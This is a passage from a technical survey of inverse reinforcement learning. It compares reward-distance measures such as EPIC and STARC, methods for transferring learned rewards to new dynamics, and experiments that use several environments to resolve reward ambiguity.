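The simplest score is regret in the training environment. Its size depends on the scale of the true reward, so *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) divides it by the difference between the best and worst possible returns. As the rival reward example showed, zero regret in training does not guarantee good transfer or correct preferences.

Regret also differs from imitation loss, which Lazzati and Metelli define as the absolute difference between a policy's return and the demonstrator's. The Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 0.1 takes action a 71% of the time and earns 6.4 on average, while a policy that always takes a earns 9. The second policy has no regret but an imitation loss of 2.6, although most people would call its higher return an improvement.

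Regret under other dynamics measures how well a learned reward transfers, but the result depends on which test environments the experimenter chooses. If every action leads to the same place, regret is zero for any reward, so easy test environments can hide a bad one. Reporting the worst regret over a set of environments is a stricter test, though the worst regret over ten mazes is only a lower bound on the worst over all mazes.

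Relearning means freezing the inferred reward and training a new policy on it from scratch. It matters for methods that train a reward and a policy together, because the policy can do well even if the final reward is bad, as happened with two rewards in the maze that Gleave and colleagues used. In a small tabular environment with an exact solver, relearning needs no separate step, because the solver already computes the best policy from the inferred reward.

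For preference inference, the score is the distance between the stated and true differences in return. This is the only policy-based score that directly tests how strong a preference is, but it requires both differences to be on a common scale, which an optimal demonstrator doesn't provide.

The volume of the feasible set measures ambiguity directly. The set is unbounded, so the experimenter must limit the rewards, and the choice of limits affects the result. More importantly, volume is a poor guide to harm. Suppose the four rewards p, q, x and y in the example lie between −1 and 1. Seeing an optimal demonstrator take a rules out half of this box. Seeing it take b after the swap only reduces what remains from 50% to about 46% of the box, but the part ruled out contained every reward that leads to the wrong choice after the swap.

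### Distances between rewards

Comparing two rewards directly avoids training a policy. The obvious measure is the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two reward tables. Skalse and colleagues point out that this distance can be large for rewards that rank all policies the same way, such as r and 100r, and tiny for rewards that rank them in opposite ways, such as 0.001r and −0.001r. Subtracting each reward's mean and dividing by its size fixes this and gives a distance between 0 and 2, but potential shaping still changes the distance.

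Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to ignore shaping as well. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s by a random action to a random next state, and let M be the average of m over all states. EPIC first replaces each reward by

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.

Shaping with a potential that is 1 higher in s lowers both r(s, a, s′) and m(s) by 1, so the change cancels. The same happens for s′. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

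EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they are equivalent and 1 if they are opposite. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret under any dynamics, provided that the sample covers the transitions the best policies make. Regret is at most 16K/(1 − γ) times the distance times the size of the reward, where K grows as coverage gets worse. Even with uniform coverage of three states and two actions, K can be 18, which makes the factor 2,880 at γ = 0.9, so the bound is useful only when the distance is close to zero.

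EPIC computes m using random next states, which include jumps that can't happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward was never trained on such transitions, so its values for them are arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) instead draws the next states from a model of the environment. Its Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) predicted policy performance better than EPIC for learned rewards in two simulated physical tasks.

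STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, removes next-state redistribution too. Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances with three steps. One way to do the first step is to fix any policy, for example the random one, compute its value V under the reward r, and replace r by

c(r)(s, a) = the expected value, over next states s′, of r(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′).

The first step computes how much better or worse it is to take action a once than to follow the fixed policy. The second step divides the result by its size, and the third measures the distance between the two standardised rewards. If the second and third steps both use the L2 norm, the distance ranges from 0 to 2.

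A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Otherwise, it gives upper and lower bounds on regret. Suppose someone switches from one policy to another whose return under the inferred reward is at least as high. The loss in true return is at most a constant times the distance times the range of possible returns, and for some pair of policies it is at least a smaller constant times the same product. EPIC has no such lower bound, and its upper bound depends on the size of the reward, which can be very large even if all policies have nearly the same return. A STARC distance holds only for one set of dynamics, so to judge transfer, the experimenter has to compute it with the dynamics of the test environment.

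### Do the distances predict performance?

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on four learned rewards in the maze. One was learned from reward labels and one from comparisons, and their distances from the true reward were 0.036 and 0.069 with random exploration as coverage. Policies trained on them had returns of −5.5 and −5.6, against −5.2 for the true reward. The other two came from adversarial IRL, which trains a reward and a policy against each other. Their distances were 0.57 and 0.78, and their returns were −27 and −31. The good and bad rewards still differed in the same way after a wall moved. With only four rewards in two clusters, the test can show little more than that EPIC separates good rewards from terrible ones.

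The larger test is by Skalse and colleagues, who generated random decision processes with 32 states and 4 actions and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. For each pair, they computed the regret of the best policies, then checked how well 223 measures tracked it. With the L2 measure throughout, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. Using sums of absolute differences raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. Such details can matter more than the choice of method, since the correlation fell to 0.052 for one variant of EPIC with a different measure of size and distance.

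STARC does better than EPIC here, which is not surprising because EPIC ignores the dynamics by design and the regret in this test depends on them. A correlation of 0.856 leaves about a quarter of the variation in regret unexplained. A correlation of that size is good enough for comparing methods over many runs, but less suitable for deciding whether one particular reward is safe to use.

The distance between two reward functions becomes hard to compute outside small tabular environments. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states, Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct distance is 0. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. These estimates ranked the three rewards correctly, but the individual values meant little on their own.

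### When the scores disagree

Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a 3-by-3 grid. When moves always succeed, both rewards have the same best policy, so regret is zero, although their EPIC distance is 0.27. When the agent may slip, the best policies differ, and the one for Cliff takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to stay away from a cell with a penalty of 4.

The rival reward in the S, X, Y example produces a wider spread of scores. In the table, both actions are available in X and Y but have no effect there. EPIC treats all states and actions as equally likely and uses each state-action pair once, with the state it leads to. STARC uses the random policy and the L2 measure.

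| Score of the rival reward against the true one | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance without scale and constants (0 to 2) | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| EPIC distance (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| STARC distance (0 to 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Regret | 0 | 9 |
| Error in the value of always taking a over always taking b | 0 | 18 |
| Error in the value of X over Y | 10 | 10 |

Before the swap, STARC standardises both rewards to the same table, in which a is 4.5 better than the random policy, b is 4.5 worse, and nothing else matters. The swap reverses the two signs for the true reward but not for the rival, which gives the largest possible distance. The EPIC distance is already well above zero before the swap because EPIC doesn't use the fact that a leads to X. This makes EPIC useful for warning about transfer but misleading for anyone who only wants to imitate.

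The last row is the most awkward because it shows that a learner can have a perfect STARC distance and no regret, yet still be wrong by 10 about how much the agent values X over Y. STARC concerns how policies rank from the usual starting point and doesn't measure the difference in value between two states.

### Separating ambiguity from other errors

A bad score can come from sampling error as well as reward ambiguity, because a learner with too few trajectories may misestimate how often the demonstrator takes each action. The cleanest control is to give the learner the demonstrator's full policy. Both of Lazzati and Metelli's studies do this in their simulations, so the remaining error can't come from sampling. An easier check is to keep adding trajectories and see whether the error falls towards zero or levels off.

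Collecting more trajectories of the same kind may not fix poor coverage, because they may never reach the states that matter. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to demonstrate this. It equals the true reward except near one spot far from the goal, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on expert transitions and 0.017 on random exploration, yet policies trained on Mirage had a return of −30. Mixing expert and random behaviour raised the distance to 0.40, because the mixture often got around the wall and then strayed from the goal. Experiments that use demonstrations can control for coverage by starting the demonstrator in every state.

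Function approximation, which replaces a table with a neural network or another formula, adds errors on transitions the learner has not seen. Rerunning the experiment with a table removes these errors. If the failure also disappears, ambiguity alone did not cause it. It is less safe to conclude that ambiguity played no part, because a network also restricts which rewards the learner can represent and so acts as another selection rule.

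A wrong behavioural model can shift the whole feasible set away from the true reward. Experiments control for this by simulating the demonstrator with exactly the model that the learner assumes, including the same β or α. This removes that source of error, but it also makes the learner's task easier than learning from real people, who Skalse and Abate stress fit none of the standard models.

Experiments with several environments also need a control for the amount of data. If a learner does better after seeing demonstrations from a second environment, the new dynamics may have ruled out wrong rewards, or the extra data may have improved the learner's estimates. To tell these apart, the experimenter can add an environment that is equivalent for the reward, meaning it cannot narrow the set of feasible rewards further. Any improvement must then come from better estimates.

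For MCE demonstrators, Rolland and colleagues give a test that identifies such environments. Each environment contributes a set of linear equations and one unknown soft value per state. The test compares the number of independent equations (the rank) with and without the new environment. If the rank rises by exactly the number of states, the new equations only determine the new soft values and don't constrain the reward further. Every reward that fits the old environments then also gives the best policy in the new one. The test requires accurate dynamics, because a small error in the estimated probabilities can change the rank.

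## Policies learned from one environment

According to the theory, a policy can do well in the demonstrator's own environment even if the learner never finds the true reward. Abbeel and Ng tested this in 2004 with an algorithm that searches for a policy whose discounted feature totals match the demonstrator's.

### Matching feature totals

Let μ(π) be the list of each feature's total under a policy π, and let μ_E be the demonstrator's list. If the true reward weights the features by w, the two returns differ by w · (μ(π) − μ_E). This difference is at most the length of w times the distance between the two lists. Abbeel and Ng allow only weights of length 1 or less, so a policy within distance ε of the demonstrator's totals earns within ε of the demonstrator's return for any true weights within that limit.

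The simpler of their two versions works like this:

1. Pick any policy and compute its totals.
2. Subtract these from the demonstrator's totals and use the differences as reward weights.
3. Compute the best policy for that reward.
4. Mix it with the earlier policies, by drawing one of them at random before each run, so that the average totals move towards the demonstrator's.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the mixture until the remaining distance is at most ε.

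The weights in step 2 measure only the remaining difference between the demonstrator's feature totals and those of the current mixture. In the S, X, Y example, let the features be the time spent in X and the time spent in Y. The demonstrator's totals are 9 and 0. If the search starts with the policy that takes b, whose totals are 0 and 9, the weights are 9 and −9. The best policy under these weights takes a, which matches the demonstrator exactly, so the search ends. The weights falsely imply that the agent dislikes Y as much as it likes X. If the search had started with the policy that takes a, it would have matched the demonstrator and stopped at once without inferring a reward.

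Abbeel and Ng's main test used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 blocks with one feature each. About one block in ten had a reward, and 30% of the agent's actions failed and produced a random move. With only a few demonstrated trajectories, the algorithm came close to the demonstrator's return. A learner that copied the demonstrator's action in every cell it had seen, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more trajectories. The comparison slightly favors the algorithm, because its score is that of the best policy it returned, and a user would need some way to identify that policy.

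Their theorem requires far more trajectories than the experiment did. With 64 features and γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 100, and guaranteeing a return within 10 of the demonstrator's with 95% confidence takes about 100,000 trajectories. This requirement depends on the number of features but not the number of cells, which explains the advantage over copying cell by cell.

Abbeel and Ng also learned policies for five driving styles in a highway simulator, each from two minutes of driving by one of them. The policies recognisably imitated all five styles, including one in which the driver hit as many cars as possible. The learned reward weights mostly made sense, but they were less reliable than the driving. The "nice" driver was supposed to prefer the right lane, then the middle, then the left, but the weights for the middle and left lanes were nearly equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077.

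Feature matching also works for a group of demonstrators who want roughly the same thing. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia assume that each person's reward weights are a noisy copy of some common weights. They prove that matching the group's average feature totals earns about as much, under the common weights, as following a randomly chosen member. In the worst case no method can do better, because two common rewards with different best policies can produce the same mix of behaviour in the group. In their construction, only a third of the group takes the best of three actions. Here ambiguity limits performance in the training environment itself, because the aim is to beat the average demonstrator and the data don't identify a policy that would.

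### Training a new policy on a frozen reward

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to the policies their method produces, so an observer who keeps only the reward loses it. Relearning, which trains a new policy on the learned reward, tests how useful that reward is on its own. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) ran such tests in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using rewards learned from comparisons, which in theory give more information about the reward than demonstrations do.

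McKinney and colleagues alternate between training a policy, which they call the sampler, and learning a reward. The sampler collects short segments of behaviour. A simulated judge compares pairs of segments and prefers the first with probability exp(R₁)/(exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)), where R₁ and R₂ are the true rewards collected in the two segments. The researchers fit a neural network reward to these judgements, train the sampler on that reward, and repeat. Finally, they train a new policy, the relearner, on the frozen reward and score both policies by the true reward.

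The first task was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running fast with little effort. Each run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments. Only the sampler's training budget varied, from 1 million to 8 million steps. Each budget had ten runs of reward learning, with five relearners per run. A larger budget raised the sampler's true return but lowered that of the relearners, so choosing a reward by the sampler's return alone would have selected the worst one for retraining.

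McKinney and colleagues suspect that the mix of segments is the cause. A sampler trained for 8 million steps soon runs well, so nearly all the segments it sends to the judge show good running. With 1 million steps, the segments cover bad, middling and good running more evenly. A relearner starts by flailing, and a reward network trained on few examples of flailing gives it poor guidance on how to improve. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out ordinary training trouble, because a relearner in HalfCheetah could also get stuck even if the reward were good.

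In McKinney and colleagues' second task, a wall with a gap two cells wide divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside and an outside room, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. An exact solver computes the relearner's policy, so bad results must come from the reward. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The researchers then trained five networks on resampled data and averaged their outputs. In a test with 20 random seeds, every relearner now did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers hardly changed.

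The samplers spent most of their time inside, so the comparisons contained little about the outside room. The network still assigns values to the cells there, and sometimes it gives one of them a higher value than any cell inside. A solver with access to the whole grid will then send the agent to that cell. Averaging networks helps because their errors tend to differ. If five networks had independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, the error of their average would have a standard deviation of about 4.5.

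The ambiguity in the two-room grid comes from states the data did not cover, not from potential shaping. The learned reward depends only on the current state, and noisy comparisons of segments would determine it up to a constant if the segments covered both rooms. More segments from the uncovered states would therefore resolve this ambiguity, but extra demonstrations cannot resolve the ambiguity that shaping causes.

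The effect of the training budget is less certain than the effect of averaging, because the evidence for it comes only from HalfCheetah. McKinney and colleagues also looked for it in a 10-by-10 grid with a reward in the far corner. Longer training did not noticeably hurt the relearners there, although the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward started to grow after 400,000 steps. The researchers suggest that in such a small task the sampler either finds the best policy for the learned reward, and the relearner does equally well, or explores too little for reward learning to work.

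### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the dynamics change, coverage is not enough, because shaping can break a reward that was perfect in training. Adversarial IRL was an early attempt to remove the shaping during learning. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy against a classifier that tries to tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The classifier puts the probability that a step came from the demonstrator at

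D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)),

where f is a learned function and π is the current policy. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which works out as f − log π(a | s). The second term is the entropy bonus of the MCE model with α = 1.

If f may depend freely on the state and action, training ends with f equal to the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. This is the log-policy reward again, and Fu and colleagues report several cases where it merely encouraged a new policy to mimic the demonstrator after the environment had changed. Their remedy is to split f into two parts:

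f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The second part, h, has the form of a shaping term and can account for any shaping, so that g doesn't have to. Both g and h are neural networks in the larger tasks. After training, the learner discards h and keeps g as the reward. In the S, X, Y example, h is higher by 10 in X than in Y (in the units of the true reward), and g is higher by 1, which is the correct difference. A policy trained on g switches to b after the swap.

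Fu and colleagues first checked this in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where one state gave a reward of 1 and the rest gave nothing. The method could recover the true reward exactly, up to a constant. In larger simulated control tasks, they learned a reward in one environment and used it to train a policy in another with very different dynamics. State-only rewards led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while methods that ignored shaping failed. As the theory predicts, when the dynamics did not change, adversarial IRL did about as well as generative adversarial imitation learning, a similar method that yields no usable reward.

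The guarantee requires that the demonstrator follow the MCE model, that its true reward depend only on the state, and that the adversarial training converge. If the true reward also depends on the effort of an action, g cannot represent that dependence. The result that g equals the true reward plus a constant also assumes deterministic dynamics, since otherwise f is evaluated on only one of the possible next states at a time. Fu and colleagues add a theorem that only state-only rewards can work under all dynamics. This is too strong as stated, because a shaped reward that keeps its dependence on the next state also works under all dynamics with the same discount factor.

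The remaining condition, decomposability, requires that a sum f(s) + g(s′) of one function of the current state and another of the next state determine both functions up to constants. This fails on a grid coloured like a chessboard if the agent has to move to a neighbouring cell at every step. The agent then alternates between black and white cells whatever it does, so an extra reward of 5 on every black cell raises the return of all policies by the same amount. The extra reward therefore can't be inferred from the demonstrations, even though it depends only on the state. If the inferred reward includes it by mistake and the agent can stand still in the new environment, the trained policy may stay on a black cell forever.

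The f-IRL method, which also learns state-only rewards, needs the same condition, which *f-IRL* (2020) calls mild. The condition is mild in many gridworlds. If an agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is, it no longer has to alternate and the problem disappears.

Later results, including those from Gleave and colleagues' maze, have been less encouraging. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) cite several other reports of poor transfer, which attribute it to decomposability or gaps in the proof. They argue that the training algorithm is the cause. Their argument depends on replacing decomposability with the condition that P − I has rank one less than the number of states, where P is the table of next-state probabilities under the demonstrator's policy and I is the identity matrix. They prove that large random tables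 almost always satisfy this condition.

But this condition is too weak, because the chessboard grid satisfies it and the extra 5 on the black cells still can't be detected. A noisy demonstrator can eventually get from any cell to any other, which is enough to give P − I the required rank. Large random tables are also an odd model of a maze, since they let every state lead to every other in a single step, although Zhang and colleagues extend the analysis to cases with some known obstacles. Their practical advice may still be good. They recommend inferring the reward with an algorithm that learns only from fresh experience, and training the new policy with one that reuses old experience. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes the same combination.

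### The angle between two environments

When rewards depend on actions, a state-only reward cannot be correct, and an observer who sees only one environment cannot remove any of the shaping ambiguity from the inferred reward. That ambiguity leads to bad behaviour after some changes in dynamics but hardly matters after others. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) use an angle to measure this difference in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

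Rewards can be pictured as points on a plane. The training environment leaves the reward undetermined in one direction, so every reward on a straight line through the true one fits the demonstrations. Shaping in the test environment gives a second line through the true reward, and every reward on that line leads to the right policy there. A learner may return any reward on the first line, and the harm depends on how far that reward is from the second. There is no harm if the lines coincide. If they cross at an angle θ, a learned reward at distance D from the true one is D sin θ from the second line.

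Real problems have more than two dimensions, so the lines become flat subspaces with one direction per state. Two subspaces have a whole series of angles between them, the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest that remains among directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on. The largest of these angles governs transfer from a single environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the loss in the new environment is at most

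(2/η) × the larger of 2ε/σ and D² sin² θ_max.

Here ε measures how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal under the inferred reward, D is the greatest distance between any two rewards the learner allows, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. The angles are small when the dynamics are similar, so a reward inferred in one environment is safe to use after small changes to the dynamics, as long as the rewards are bounded.

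The bound on the rewards matters a great deal, because a small angle between environments is reassuring only if the learner also has good reason to rule out distant rewards. In the S, X, Y example, the largest angle between the environments before and after the swap is only about 13°, but the rival reward still fails because it lies at a distance of about 9 from the true one.

The second angle matters when the learner has demonstrations from two environments. If it is above zero, the two environments together determine the reward up to an added constant. The first angle is always zero because no environment reveals that constant. Checking that the second angle is above zero is equivalent to the rank test of Rolland and colleagues, but that test gives only a yes or a no, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show with a two-state example that a yes can be useless in practice.

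In one example, state 1 gives a reward of 1 per step and state 0 gives nothing. In the first environment, the actions have no effect. In the second, one action in state 0 raises the chance of staying there by a small amount β. The rank test succeeds for any β above zero. But with β = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the demonstrator takes that action 49.8% of the time, compared with 50.2% if its reward had the opposite sign. An observer needs tens of thousands of choices in that state to tell the two rewards apart. Confusing the two has a visible effect in a third environment, where the agent can decide whether to stay in state 1. A policy trained on the reversed reward stays 36% of the time, when it should stay 66% of the time.

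On the sheet of paper, limited data widens each line into a strip. Two strips of half-width w that cross at an angle θ overlap in a diamond whose far corners are w/sin(θ/2) from the true reward. This distance is 1.4w at 90°, 11w at 10°, and 115w at 1°. The bound on the loss grows with its square.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the prediction in a windy 6-by-6 grid. Two demonstrators had the same hidden reward, which was 1 or −1 for ten random state-action pairs and zero elsewhere, but one acted in a north wind and the other in an east wind. The wind pushed the agent one extra cell with a probability of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1, and a higher probability gave a larger second angle. The learner received between a thousand and a million 100-step trajectories from each demonstrator. It then trained policies for two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind and the four actions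 rotated, so that "right" moved the agent down.

Over ten repetitions, stronger wind brought the inferred reward closer to the true one and lowered the median loss in both new environments, most clearly in the one with rotated actions. That environment has no wind, so the benefit is hard to explain by a similarity between windy training and the test. With a small angle, the result depended heavily on the search's random starting reward, as expected if a long line of rewards fit the data. Even with a large angle, the method needed very many demonstrations.

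The theorem is of little use as a guarantee because its constants are very large. For the usual entropy bonus with α = 1, rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.9, one factor in the two-environment bound is e²⁰, or about 485 million. The angle is more useful for ranking environments than for predicting a loss, and researchers have started to use it this way. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates sets of test dynamics with chosen angles between them, so that rewards transfer equally well between all pairs in some sets and unequally in others.

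### Averaging over the rewards that fit

A learner with data from only one environment and no reason to assume a state-only reward still has to pick a policy for the new environment. Lazzati and Metelli propose the policy with the lowest average regret over the feasible set of rewards. Finding it doesn't take much computation. Regret is the best possible return minus the policy's return, and the best possible return doesn't depend on the policy. The policy's return is a discounted sum of rewards, so averaging it over many reward functions gives the same result as computing it once with the average reward. The learner therefore only has to find the average of the feasible rewards, which they call the centroid, and compute the best policy for it.

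To avoid the bias of the uniform prior, Lazzati and Metelli limit the value of each state and the amount by which each action falls short of the best one, instead of limiting each reward separately. With these limits, the centroids for the other two behavioural models are as simple as the log-policy reward of the MCE model. For a Boltzmann demonstrator, the reward for an action is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the most frequent action in the same state. For an optimal demonstrator that always takes the same action in a given state, the demonstrated action gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. In states that this demonstrator never enters, every action gets 1 divided by the number of actions.

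These formulas can be computed without knowing the dynamics and, in the optimal case, from little data. If the demonstrator enters 20 states and each trajectory has at least a 10% chance of reaching any given one, about 60 trajectories give the exact centroid with 95% confidence. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that the best policy for the centroid is optimal for the true reward in the training environment.

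In the test with reversed arrows, the centroid policies mostly repeated the demonstrator's actions. One demonstrator moved right for a few steps and then stopped. The centroid policy was close to a policy designed to match the demonstrator's state and action frequencies as closely as possible in the new grid. The results were similar for noisy demonstrators and persisted when the discount factor also changed.

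Whether the agent should repeat the demonstrator's actions depends on what the demonstrator wanted, which can't be determined by comparing policies. If the demonstrator wanted to reach a certain cell, repeating its actions takes the agent the wrong way. The simulations show what the method does when it has no other information, but not whether that is right. Lazzati and Metelli treat the weighting of rewards as a mathematical device and don't claim that real demonstrators' rewards follow it.

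The centroid for an optimal demonstrator sometimes does more than repeat actions. Suppose X and Y in the S, X, Y example each have two actions with no effect. The demonstrator goes to X and always takes the same action there, so that action gets a reward of 1 per step. It never enters Y, where both actions get 0.5. After the swap, b leads to X and is worth 9, while a is worth 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so the centroid policy correctly switches to b. The method gives familiar states a bonus, and here the familiar state happens to be the one the agent values. The formulas for noisy demonstrators have no such bonus.

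### Estimating the new values directly

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) resolve the ambiguity by assuming a fixed reward for one anchor action in each state. They then study how errors in estimating the reward function affect the policy in the new environment.

The obvious approach, called modular, first estimates the reward from the demonstrations and then solves the new environment as if that estimate were exact, so any error in the estimate carries over. The coupled approach solves the equations for both environments together as a minimax problem. One set of functions gives candidate values, and another is chosen to reveal where those values violate the equations. Solving them jointly adds a correction to the new environment's equation, so that a small misfit in the demonstration environment's equations has no first-order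 effect on the result. If the misfit shrinks by a factor of ten, its direct effect on the new values shrinks by about a factor of a hundred. The correction does not remove errors in the estimated dynamics of either environment.

They compared the approaches in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations. "No treatment" was the anchor action. The new environment differed in its dynamics, its discount factor and the α of the policy to be learned. The learner had 2,500 episodes of 20 steps from the demonstrator and 25,000 from the new environment. A third method, coupled-offset, starts from the modular solution and learns a joint correction. The table gives averages over ten datasets and ten random seeds for α = 0.05, the lowest setting.

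| | Modular | Coupled | Coupled-offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret in the new environment | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| Mean squared error of state values | 83.4 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Mean squared error of the reward | 5.6 | 4.8 | 18.6 |

Coupling removes about 92% of the error in the state values and less than 2% of the regret. Hao and colleagues find the same pattern at higher α. At α = 0.2, coupling reduces the error in the state values from 72.8 to 6.3, but regret only from 0.0595 to 0.0570. The modular method makes its large errors on the actions that its own policy chooses, but it still chooses nearly the same actions as the other two methods. Coupling improves the policy consistently but only slightly, so it matters much more to someone who wants to know how good a patient's prospects are under that policy than to someone who only needs the policy.

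In the last row, coupled-offset has more than three times the reward error of the modular method but slightly lower regret, so judging a transferred reward by its distance from the true one can be misleading. Much of coupled-offset's error comes from the no-treatment action. The method recovers every other reward by comparison with this action, so an error there affects all of them.

These numbers don't measure the harm from ambiguity, because Hao and colleagues define the true reward as the one that satisfies the anchor. If the anchor is wrong, the coupled method estimates the wrong reward more accurately than the modular method does. With the zero anchors that produce the rival reward in the S, X, Y example, both methods would choose action a after the swap, given enough data.

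## Experiments that observe the agent in several environments

A learner with demonstrations from one environment has to guess among the rewards that fit them. Demonstrations from a second environment can provide evidence for choosing between those rewards, as the swap did for the rival reward in the S, X, Y example. Amin and Singh illustrate the problem with a maze in which the agent takes a shortest path from every square to a square x and stays there. The only reward may be at x, or there may also be a smaller reward at another square, y, which the agent collects whenever its shortest path to x passes through y. Both possibilities lead to the same policy, so no amount of watching the agent in this maze can distinguish them.

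Amin and Singh then move the walls. In one new maze the agent makes a detour through y, which would make no sense if y were worthless. In another it settles at y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no other rewards on the way, settling seven steps sooner is the better choice only if y gives at least 0.9⁷, or 48%, of what x gives per step. If the agent still headed for x when x was 10 steps away and y was 4, y could give at most 0.9⁶, or 53%, of what x gives. Each maze adds inequalities like these, and only the rewards that satisfy all of them remain feasible.

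### Finding every reward by binary search

An experimenter who can choose any dynamics needs few environments. Amin and Singh's procedure has two stages and uses only two actions.

In the first stage, the experimenter pairs the states. One action keeps the agent in its current state and the other moves it to the partner state, so the agent's choice shows which of the two it prefers. A policy gives an action for every state, so one experiment compares all the pairs and halves the number of candidates for the best state. With d states, the experimenter needs about log₂ d experiments to find the best state and about log₂ d more to find the worst.

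The second stage assigns the best state a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0. In every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that sends it permanently to the best or the worst state. If the agent refuses a gamble with a 50% chance of the best state, its current state is worth more than 0.5, and the next experiment offers a 75% chance. Each experiment halves the range of possible values for all these states at once. The total number of experiments grows with log(d/ε), where ε is the largest error the experimenter will accept. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, seven experiments find the best state, seven find the worst, and six more estimate the values of the others.

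The search takes only twenty experiments partly because each one shows the agent's choice in all 100 states. In practice, this would mean starting the agent in every state. The procedure also assumes that the agent never makes mistakes. Towards the end of the search, the gamble and the certain option are almost equally good, so a noisy demonstrator would choose between them nearly at random.

### Choosing among mazes

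A maze builder can move walls but can't make a single step lead from one corner to the opposite one. For this more realistic case, Amin and Singh propose a greedy method. For each candidate maze, it computes the least volume that the demonstration could rule out from the feasible set, and it picks the maze where this minimum is largest. If the best possible strategy is guaranteed to rule out a certain volume with n mazes, the greedy method comes within ε of that volume after n ln(V/ε) mazes, where V is an upper bound on the starting volume.

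The experiments used 10-by-10 grid mazes with a discount factor of 0.8. One random square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1, and the rest gave nothing. The learner saw the agent's full policy in each maze and picked a reward with Ng and Russell's linear program, extended to several mazes. The greedy method chose each maze from ten random candidates and estimated volumes from 1,000 sampled rewards. The score was the largest error on any square, averaged over 20 runs.

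With a single maze, the lowest error across 100 random mazes and a range of sparsity penalties was above 5. After 25 mazes, the error was 0.27 with the greedy method and 0.97 with the better of two ways of drawing mazes at random. The greedy method reached 0.97 after 16 mazes.

A learner that gets the main square right but misses one of the small rewards has an error of 1. The error of 0.97 therefore suggests that random mazes often left a small reward undetected, and the error of 0.27 suggests that the chosen mazes usually did not. However, the learner had help with the scale of the rewards, because it was given a maximum of 10 and the linear program pushes the largest reward up to that limit. The sparsity penalty also suited a grid in which 94 of the 100 squares had no reward.

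### When two environments are enough

A noisy demonstrator supplies equations where an optimal one supplies inequalities, so two environments can be enough. Under the MCE model, every reward that fits a policy π is the log-policy reward plus a shaping term:

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × the expected value, over next states s′, of v(s′),

where v is the soft value function. Cao and colleagues prove that one environment leaves v completely open. A demonstrator with the same reward in a second environment gives a second formula, with its own policy, dynamics, discount factor and v. Both formulas must yield the same reward. Subtracting one from the other therefore gives one equation for each state-action pair, with two unknowns per state. A grid with 25 cells and four actions has 100 equations for 50 unknowns.

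Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if adding a constant is the only change to the reward that counts as potential shaping in both. They prove that two such environments determine the reward up to a constant, provided that some reward fits both policies. As long as the demonstrator uses every action, data from one environment can't contradict the MCE model, because the log-policy reward fits. But if no single reward fits the policies from two environments, then either the demonstrator doesn't follow the model or its reward changed between the two.

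The definition is awkward to check directly, so Rolland and colleagues turned it into a calculation. For each action, they place the matrix I − γ₁P₁ for the first environment beside I − γ₂P₂ for the second, where P₁ and P₂ hold the next-state probabilities for that action. They then stack these pairs for all the actions into one matrix. The two environments determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix is one less than twice the number of states.

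Suppose an agent lives in two rooms. In one environment, action a keeps it in its room and b takes it to the other. In the other environment the two actions trade places. With γ = 0.9 in both, the table is:

| | Room 1, first environment | Room 2, first environment | Room 1, second environment | Room 2, second environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action a in room 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |
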